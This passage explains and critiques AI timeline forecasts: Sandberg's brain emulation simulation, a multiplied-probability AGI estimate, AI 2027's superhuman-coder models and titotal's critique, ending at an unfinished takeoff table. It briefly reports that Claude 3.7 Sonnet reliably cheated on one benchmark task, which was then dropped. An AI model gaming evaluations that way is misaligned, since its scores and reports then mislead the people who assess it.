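Sandberg (2014), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made such a calculation for whole brain emulation, one possible route to human-level AI, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. Sandberg identified four prerequisites: enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a good enough scanner, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

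In each run, the simulation draws the following values at random.

| Input | How Sandberg modelled it |
|---|---|
| Computing power needed | Depends on how fine the detail must be, most likely around the electrical behaviour of individual neurons |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Future price of computing | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of historical data |
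| Start of large-scale scanning research | Some time in the next 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to develop the neuroscience | Counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The first three inputs determine when the hardware is ready, meaning that the budget can buy enough computing. Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Sandberg took the latest of these three dates in every run, so his forecast avoids merge bias. The dates for scanning and neuroscience are positively correlated because a late shared start delays both.

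In 100,000 runs, the median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The order in which the steps are completed affects how much warning there will be, as well as the date. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, so there will be plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades in which outsiders saw no progress, and computing might be cheap enough to run a great many copies at once.

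The dates cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. In 20% of runs, computing never became cheap enough, so the chance of emulation by 2064 was 40% rather than 50%. Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data and a different curve.

| Data and curve for computing prices | Median, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data, S-shaped | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
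| Older data, S-shaped | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None in principle, as the curve has no ceiling |

Emulation is less likely with the older data than with the newer data, even though its median date is five years earlier. With the older data, its chance by 2074 is only 37%, which is lower than its chance by 2064 with the newer data. The median is earlier because many of the slow runs now never succeed, and the median includes only runs that do.

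Replacing the S-shaped curve with an exponential one moves the median by 51 years, almost twice the interquartile range of the main forecast. The range from a single simulation therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. Sandberg wanted readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combined his own guesses.

He also left out some things that could make the predicted date later. He assumed the neuroscience problem has a solution, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that it doesn't. He calculated energy needs separately and found that some emulations would use more electricity than the whole world was producing, but he didn't make an adequate power supply a prerequisite.

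It is too early to score the dates, but Sandberg's list of prerequisites has held up fairly well. Separating neuroscience from scanning was a good decision. Researchers have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, yet by 2023 the OpenWorm project had worked for over a decade without getting a simulated worm to crawl or eat. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* covers five organisms, from that worm to humans, and divides the field into neural recording (measuring the activity of a living brain), connectomics (mapping the connections) and computational neuroscience. Sandberg's list has no separate step for neural recording.

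However, the forecast would have been a poor guide to when human-level AI in general would arrive, because it covers only one route and another could be faster. The AI systems that advanced most after 2014 were not copies of any brain.

### The Uncertain Future

Sandberg's inputs were his own, but an earlier project let users supply theirs. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Users drew a probability distribution for each input with a point-and-click tool, and the application combined them into a distribution over possible futures. The inputs included

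- how long Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue;
- how much computation it would take to model the brain;
- the chance of nuclear war or another major disruption;
- the chance that people would find ways to enhance human intelligence, which would speed up science.

The calculation used a continuous-time Bayes net, a network of variables in which the state of one can affect how quickly others are likely to change. For example, a war could slow AI research, and smarter scientists could speed it up. Rayhawk and colleagues compared their approach to two of Gordon's methods, trend impact analysis and cross-impact analysis.

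They wanted to stop people from putting too much faith in a single story about the future. Many users found that the future they considered most likely had a probability of less than half.

Two people with different AI timelines could also use the application to compare their inputs and find which one caused the difference. Somebody who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt the consensus from a list of expert views beside the entry box. Seven years later, Muehlhauser still found this kind of detail missing from almost every published forecast.

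Users could change the inputs but not the structure of the network, which the makers had fixed. The site's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, explains that they simplified the model to keep the questionnaire short. Any mistake in the structure therefore affected every user's forecast, however good the inputs were.

Each user produced a different forecast, so there is no single one to score. The question about Moore's law was less informative than it looked, because AI developers increased their computing power mainly by spending more money. A user could have been right about chips and still badly underestimated the computing power available for AI.

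### Multiplying the chances of meeting a deadline

Some forecasters ask only whether each step will be complete by a given deadline, not how long it will take. Suppose the carmaker needs its battery within 8 years.

1. The chance that the chemists find the electrolyte by then is 2 in 3.
2. If they do, it has taken them 2 or 4 years, so the engineers are certain to have the sheet process by year 8.
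3. If both are ready in time, the chance that the pilot plant is also running by year 8 is 11 in 18, or 61%.

Multiplying these gives 2/3 × 1 × 11/18, or 41%, the same answer as counting the 27 combinations. The pilot plant never takes more than 6 years, so the third factor would be 100% if work on the plant could begin today. The factor is lower because the earlier steps use up some of the time.

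The product is correct, but it is only one point on the distribution. It doesn't show that the chance rises to 48% a year later or that the battery could take 21 years. The forecaster has to estimate every factor again for each new deadline. A distribution of dates covers all deadlines at once and shows whether the battery is likely to be a little late or very late if it misses one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The two took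 this to mean systems already working at scale by 2043 for under $25 an hour, which they called transformative AGI.

They estimated the chance of each event on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Event by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
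| Cheap, capable robots are available at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first estimate reflects slow progress on tasks that seem much easier than AGI, such as walking, driving and reading medical scans. The second reflects how long learning can take. People need 20 to 30 years to learn many complex jobs, largely through practice in which each attempt builds on the last. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another, learning from each, any faster than a human can. If the necessary hardware arrived only shortly before 2043, AGI that learned at human speed would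 not be ready by that year. To avoid this delay, AI would have to be trained in simulations, on huge records of human activity, or with many copies practising at once.

The third and lowest estimate starts from the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, which would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on 2023 hardware. That cost would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expect better hardware to reduce it by a factor of no more than about 100, so most of the saving would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain.

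### How far the product moves

Because the result is a product of ten estimates, small changes to all of them add up quickly.

| Change to every factor | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Add 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100% | 2.3% |
| Add 20 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100% | 7.4% |
| Halve the chance of failure | 12% |

Adding ten percentage points to each estimate makes the result almost six times higher, even though a change of that size is well within the uncertainty of most of the estimates. A reader who is slightly more optimistic about every step will therefore disagree strongly with the result. But even halving every chance of failure only just brings the result into the judges' range.

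Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers and argued that even 10% is hard to reach. For example, treating robots and chip production as certain and raising the chance of cheap running costs to 80% gives only 7%. To get above 10%, they doubled all the software and hardware factors, capping each at 100%, and removed the risk that people or AI would choose to slow down, which gave 14%.

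### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this way of forecasting a "doomed methodology". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

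The objection is partly that the forecaster has to estimate each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and people don't revise their beliefs enough when they only imagine a surprising success. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely, and a sceptic has a motive to lengthen the list. Some stages may also be unnecessary because there is another way to reach the goal. Trump, for example, won enough delegates at the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

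The battery example shows how much the first part can matter. If the three steps are always fast, middling or slow together, finding the electrolyte within 8 years means the pilot plant will also be ready by then. The last factor then rises from 61% to 100%, which raises the chance of meeting the deadline from 41% to 67%. A forecaster who still used 61% would underestimate that chance, even if the multiplication was correct.

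Avoiding extreme probabilities can cause even larger errors. Somebody who gives each of ten steps a 90% chance when 98% would be right will get a 35% chance that all ten succeed, instead of 82%. The same habit causes the opposite error when people list alternative routes. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, which is far too high if most are hopeless.

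The multiplication is still valid, because the probability that several things all happen always equals the product of their properly conditioned probabilities. Silver's forecast is only one case, picked because it went wrong, and Arbital accepts that a low initial estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable. To show that the method is generally worse than a holistic estimate, somebody would have to compare the two on many questions chosen in advance. Yudkowsky also used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work as an example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and agreed that people can misuse the method.

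### Testing the reply

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of the objection and discussed Silver's forecast. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, and that the only specific technology they assumed was the semiconductor chip. They also said that they had conditioned their estimates, for example by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world but would also face a higher risk of war and regulation. They applied the same framework to the year 2100 and got 41%, which they took as evidence that the framework doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

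The 2100 calculation answers the charge that they are unwilling to give high probabilities, since most of its factors are 90% or more. But it also reveals a weakness in the 2043 forecast. It drops the requirement that AGI learn faster than humans, because by 2100 there would be time to train it at human speed. That step is therefore necessary only if the algorithms and hardware arrive late. A simulation with dates could include the step in some runs and omit it from others, but a single product of probabilities has to average over both cases.

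The last five factors have a similar problem. If cheap AGI, robots and enough chips all exist by 2043, a war can't have prevented them from arriving on time. The last five factors make sense only if the first five mean "would happen if nothing went wrong", which isn't what conditioning on earlier success usually means. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to substantially lower their estimates of the risk of derailment. They kept their own estimate high because they expected that AGI, if it arrived in time, would arrive near the deadline.

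These criticisms are sound, but they don't justify the judges' estimates. Removing the last five factors raises the result from 0.4% to 1.1%, and removing the learning requirement as well raises it to 2.6%. The rest of the disagreement is about algorithms, running costs, robots and chips. A breakthrough that let AI run on much less computation would make several of these steps easier at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for such connections, but it is hard to tell from the final percentages whether they allowed enough.

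### The ten factors in 2026

Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, but some of the evidence behind it has changed. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which weakens one of the main examples of slow progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said, however, that commercial success this decade wouldn't surprise them. Developers have also made AI systems much better at programming and mathematics by training them on recorded human work and then letting many copies practise in parallel. This avoids decades of practice in fields where a computer can check the answer, but it helps less with tasks that AI systems must learn by acting in the physical world.

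AI systems also write text and programs for much less than $25 an hour, using far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain. The brain was therefore a poor guide to the cost of those tasks, though it may be a better guide for some others. Their caution about robots looks more justified, because cheap robots that can do most manual work still don't exist.

If a reader responds to this evidence by raising the first two factors to 90% and the third to 50%, the result is still only 4.2%, because the goal includes physical work and requires enough chips and power to do it at scale. A reader who cares only about work done on a computer can drop the factor for robots, which raises the result to 7%. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from how the goal is defined. The forecasters who in 2025 added up the gaps to a superhuman coder chose a much narrower goal, and they estimated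 how long each step would take instead of its chance of meeting a deadline.

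## Adding up the gaps to a superhuman coder

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. In one of its supporting forecasts, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder, which happens in March 2027 in the scenario. One of their two methods, which they called benchmarks-and-gaps, is a technology sequence analysis, although they didn't use that term.

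Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing in early 2024. The timelines forecast came later and did not produce the scenario's date. It mainly set out their reasoning, because moving the scenario's events by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting.

### The goal and the first step

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the coding work of AI research, which includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. Using 5% of its computing power, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown, so its dates are earlier than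 an unconditional forecast would give.

The first step is saturating RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Typical tasks include writing a script that trains a model and making existing code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because a system could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, reliably cheated on it.

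The median person scored 0.12 on these tasks after 2 hours and 0.66 after 8. Claude scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could average in 8 hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past high scores reached that level in 2026. Lifland's 80% range for the saturation date ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

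### The seven gaps

A system that saturates RE-Bench would still be a long way from replacing a company's engineers, because the benchmark's tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder. The table below gives the size of each gap as a median with an 80% range, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

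| Gap | What the AI system must now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete software projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability, clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Do this in files totalling over 500,000 lines of code, up from 20,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
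| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects whose code has to fit together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run in 30 times the number of human engineers, at 30 times their speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
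| Other gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

Each milestone keeps the requirements of the previous one and adds another. The steps therefore come one after another, and each estimate covers only the extra progress needed. The gap for parallel projects is so small because Lifland thought a system that could manage very large codebases would already have most of the skills for them.

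The medians add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch. Most of the disagreement is about the gaps with the least data. FutureSearch's estimate for the time horizon gap is the lowest of the three, but its other six gaps add up to 62 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters roughly accept the date for RE-Bench as common ground. Their extra months may include some double counting. The reasons printed for their "feedback loops" and "other gaps" estimates, which make up 33 of their 75 months, are word for word the same, though this could also be a copying error.

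Lifland's figures rely heavily on judgement. For the time horizon gap, his medians imply that a system that saturates RE-Bench can do tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability and needs to reach about 90 hours, which takes five doublings. At 3 months per doubling, the gap would be 15 months. The simulation, which varies all of these numbers, gives 18 months.

For engineering complexity, he guessed that the larger codebase was equivalent to making the whole task four times as big, which is two doublings, or 6 months. He then halved this to 3 months because nothing else about the task gets harder at that step, and gave a range of a factor of six in either direction.

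The feedback estimate is a product of three guesses. Removing the automatic scoring on RE-Bench might set progress back 1 to 18 months. Very vague tasks might be 2 to 10 times harder than that, but the earlier steps would already have closed most of the gap, leaving 10% to 50% of it. Lifland asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine these and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months. If the three ranges are independent and lognormal, the product is closer to 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of about 4 months instead of 6.

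The last row covers "everything else" and accounts for 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. People in the fault-tree experiment put far too little in a similar category, so these allowances may well be too small. *Comments on AI 2027* makes the related objection that forecasters keep discovering new gaps once AI systems have passed the original ones. A reply there accepts this danger but points out that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clear that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding.

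### From months of progress to dates

The simulation turns these estimates into a date in five operations.

1. Draw a date for the saturation of RE-Bench.
2. Draw a size for every gap and add them up. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, because if one capability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too.
3. Convert the total into calendar time, using a rate of progress that rises as AI systems help with the research.
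4. Slow progress down from about 2028 or 2029, when companies can no longer increase their spending and staff as quickly.
5. Subtract the few months by which a company's internal systems are ahead of the ones it has released.

The correlation widens the range, as it did with the battery, but adding medians can still underestimate the total. If all seven of Lifland's gaps were lognormal with that correlation, the median total would be a little over 50 months, while their medians add up to 42.5.

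The third operation has a large effect. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms account for half of AI progress and extra computing power for the other half, and that AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's median estimate is that algorithms will improve 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. If this multiplier starts at 1.1, overall progress rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 rate by the time the last gap closes. Crossing 42.5 months' worth of gaps then takes about 28 months.

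A bug made the published program give a shorter time. At the halfway point, it used a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the correct 1.87, which cuts the 28 months to about 22. Lifland's range for RE-Bench implies a median of about 19 months until saturation, so the two stages together end in September 2028. The simulation's median for him was December 2028, which is slightly later, as expected, because the September date comes from adding medians.

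| Forecaster (April 2025) | Time horizon method | Benchmarks-and-gaps | After allowing for other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2030 (2026–after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
| FutureSearch (three forecasters) | – | 2032 (2026–after 2050) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

The last column includes intuitive adjustments for factors such as geopolitics and the economy. No forecaster's median in that column is as early as 2027, but Lifland and Jurkovic note that 2027 was still one of the most likely years in every simulation. The medians are later than the most likely years because the distributions have a long tail of late dates.

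### Extrapolating the time horizon directly

The other method in the report skips RE-Bench and most of the gaps. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and works out how success depends on task length. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the system itself can run. The choice of success rate matters a lot, because a system's 50% horizon is about five times as long as its 80% horizon.

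In March 2025, the longest 80% horizon was 15 minutes. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the faster trend was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 1.5 months of working time. Lifland thought 6 months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the best engineers were the ones timed, but METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people it times are less expert and new to the code. He therefore raised the requirement to 10 years, with a range from 1 month to 1,200 years. The horizon requirement has to account for nearly all the gaps that the other method lists separately.

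A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings, while reaching 1.5 months takes about 10. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, a 45% chance to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance to growth in which each takes 10% more. The table shows the time until each requirement is met, before any speed-up from AI help.

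| Growth of the time horizon | 1.5 months needed | 10 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |
| Every doubling 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 72 months | 168 months |

With the longer requirement, the choice of curve moves the date by almost 11 years. The choice matters much less in benchmarks-and-gaps because the horizon has to double only about five times, which takes 12 to 18 months depending on the curve. Lifland put more weight on benchmarks-and-gaps because it models the gaps explicitly. But only the time horizon gap and the cost and speed gap have fairly good data, so a forecaster who distrusts the curve has to rely on much rougher estimates for the other five gaps.

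### titotal's critique and the corrections

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the report and its roughly 300 lines of code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected to the shape of the curve, the support for the parameters, the fit to past data and several differences between the text and the code.

The accelerating curve has a strange property. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

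4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years wherever it starts. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied first in a comment and then at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They withdrew one argument for acceleration, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, because titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. But they concluded that they should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance. They argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which it could reach in finite time only if the horizon's growth accelerates. They also argued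 that very long projects mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should require fewer new skills than extending it from 1 minute to 2.

The second argument, from repeated skills, is better. METR scores success in absolute terms, so a system could beat people at tasks of every length and still fail more often on longer ones, as Lifland and Jurkovic had acknowledged in a footnote. The repeated-skills argument avoids that problem, but it supports acceleration at long horizons, not a 10% cut in every doubling from 15 minutes up. Lifland had already moved toward this view in a May update, where acceleration usually begins later. titotal found the delayed version even harder to justify and also doubted the premise, since AI systems have far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of year-long ones.

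The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure or the 15-minute starting point, though the 10% figure is among its most influential numbers. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves based on different assumptions, forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

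Lifland and Kokotajlo liked that demonstration, and the May update made the 10% figure uncertain. They still defended using judgement where there are no data, arguing that the alternative to a rough model is intuition alone. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views of how closely a calculation has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. But titotal is right that 11 data points aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so a model that uses only one kind of accelerating curve will give too narrow a range, however many times it is run.

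titotal tested the fit to past data by running the model backward. By that calculation, AI research in 2025 was going about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. This turned out to be the bug in the progress multiplier, and fixing it moved the median about 9 months later. With the fix, the accelerating curve also fits the old horizon data much better and the exponential one fits worse. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* admits that this was luck, as nobody had checked the fit before publication.

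Some of the published material did not match the simulation. For RE-Bench, the simulation drew saturation dates from ranges the forecasters had entered, not from the S-shaped curve, and the two were quite different. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the ranges in one of the report's tables, but still thought the presentation misleading. A widely shared graph of the accelerating trend didn't come from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points. Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative and that the text should have been clearer on both matters.

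The critique prompted a second round of corrections. Lifland had already moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030 in the May update, after feedback from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change in that update allowed for diminishing returns to research effort. For the time horizon method, the corrections from both rounds moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

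Measured from April 2025, the expected wait almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. The new median was still well inside the original 80% range, which ran to 2039, so the range held up much better under review than the headline date of 2027. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### The model that replaced it

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which no longer adds up gaps from RE-Bench. Lifland had already agreed in his first reply to titotal that leaving the benchmark out of the calculation was plausible. Its use was partly left over from a version he and Jurkovic wrote before METR published its horizon data. Starting from RE-Bench meant guessing the time horizon, its doubling time and the speed of research at a future date, even though METR had measured the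 present horizon. titotal had shown that the guesses were inconsistent with the trend. In Lifland's version with steady growth, for instance, progress seemed to stop for about two years and then continue as before.

The new model still uses METR's 80% horizon as its main evidence. It also keeps a judgement about the horizon needed for a superhuman coder, the possibility of accelerating growth, and the feedback from AI help. It relates the horizon to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so slower growth in computing power or slower progress in algorithms delays the forecast.

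It also uses a different coding milestone, the automated coder, which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition drops the superhuman coder's requirement for 30 times the number and 30 times the speed, so dates for the two milestones aren't directly comparable.

The model is easier to check with fewer steps, but it still has to account for the difficulties that the old gaps described. A forecaster who expects vague instructions to hold AI systems back for another two years now has to raise the required horizon to reflect that. That single number is harder to argue about than a table of gaps, because two people can agree on it for different reasons.

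### The forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo (2026) reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's data, and METR's revised task suite showed faster growth than the old one. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

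Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from 3 years to 1, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at his new rate, from a forecast that moved by roughly 18 months. About a third of the change therefore came from his new opinion about the horizon required rather than from faster measured progress.

The AI Futures Project also compares real events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of that pace, the coder would arrive around March 2028; at 70% to 90%, it would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028.

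This method is much cruder than the simulation because it assumes that real progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace even when the scenario speeds up. The grade also depends on quantities that nobody measures well. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the project's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The project had since lowered that early-2025 estimate, so the grade arguably understates how much changed during the year.

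The August update combines three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, instead of relying on the time horizon alone as before. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method. One method is a simple three-parameter model based on how much AI already speeds up research. Using several methods makes the forecast less vulnerable to a flaw in any one of them, but choosing the weights adds another judgement. The August forecasts are also explicitly conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible. If a deliberate pause delays the automated coder, that delay won't count against the forecasts, but people may disagree about how long it was.

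### Which gaps anyone can check

The time horizon was the best-measured gap in the original list, but AI systems are becoming too capable for the tasks to measure it reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours.

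At the earlier ratio of about five, a horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability corresponds to roughly 3 hours at 80%. Kokotajlo requires 2,000 hours at 80%, about nine doublings more. At 4 months each, those doublings would take three years from the model's evaluation in March 2026, to about spring 2029. His April median was mid-2028. Unless the model's true horizon is well above 16 hours, growth would have to accelerate to meet his forecast, and METR can't yet reliably measure whether that is happening. Longer tasks would help METR measure it, but finding out how long each task takes means paying skilled people to spend weeks on it.

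RE-Bench is easy to check because it has automatic scores and human results for comparison. Prices and speeds are public for released models, so outsiders can follow that trend too. People can still misinterpret the data, however. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction saying that Lifland had combined cost and speed wrongly. The data he used for that gap implied 0.7 to 1.9 years, not the 0.35 to 1.5 he had started from.

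The feedback gap is partly observable. METR rates some of its tasks as messier than others, and Jurkovic measured how far success on the messy ones lagged behind. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best model in early 2025 did about as well on messy tasks as the best model 15 months earlier had done on tidy ones. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. Anyone can repeat this with newer models, and a shrinking lag would support the small estimates. But METR's messy tasks still have a definite measure of success, which a lot of research work lacks.

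Lifland and Jurkovic wrote testable milestones for engineering complexity and parallel projects, but noted that suitable benchmarks didn't exist. Specialization is visible mainly to the AI companies, which know how their systems perform on internal projects and have commercial reasons to describe the results favourably. Nobody can measure the seventh gap, "other gaps", in advance. If AI systems pass all six named milestones and the companies still need their engineers, how long they go on needing them will be the first real measurement of that gap.

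## When each step speeds up the next

Adding up step times overestimates the total when finishing one step speeds up the later ones. If the search for an electrolyte also produced a simulation program that doubled the speed of all later work, the battery's middling durations would add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 years instead of 8. Adding the original estimates misses this saving because the experts assumed there would be no such program.

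The error can be far larger when the technology itself does research. An AI system that writes research code speeds up work on its successor, which speeds up work on the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried to calculate this effect for *AI 2027* in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimated how long it would then take to reach superintelligence if the computing power used for training did not increase.

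### 118 years of human work

They estimated two things for each gap between milestones. One is the time human researchers would need to cross it alone. The other is the progress multiplier, or how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes five weeks' worth of progress on algorithms and data in one week. The forecast has three milestones after the superhuman coder:

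- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments. Like the superhuman coder, it is 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the people it replaces.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the company's median researcher, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
- Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

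| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
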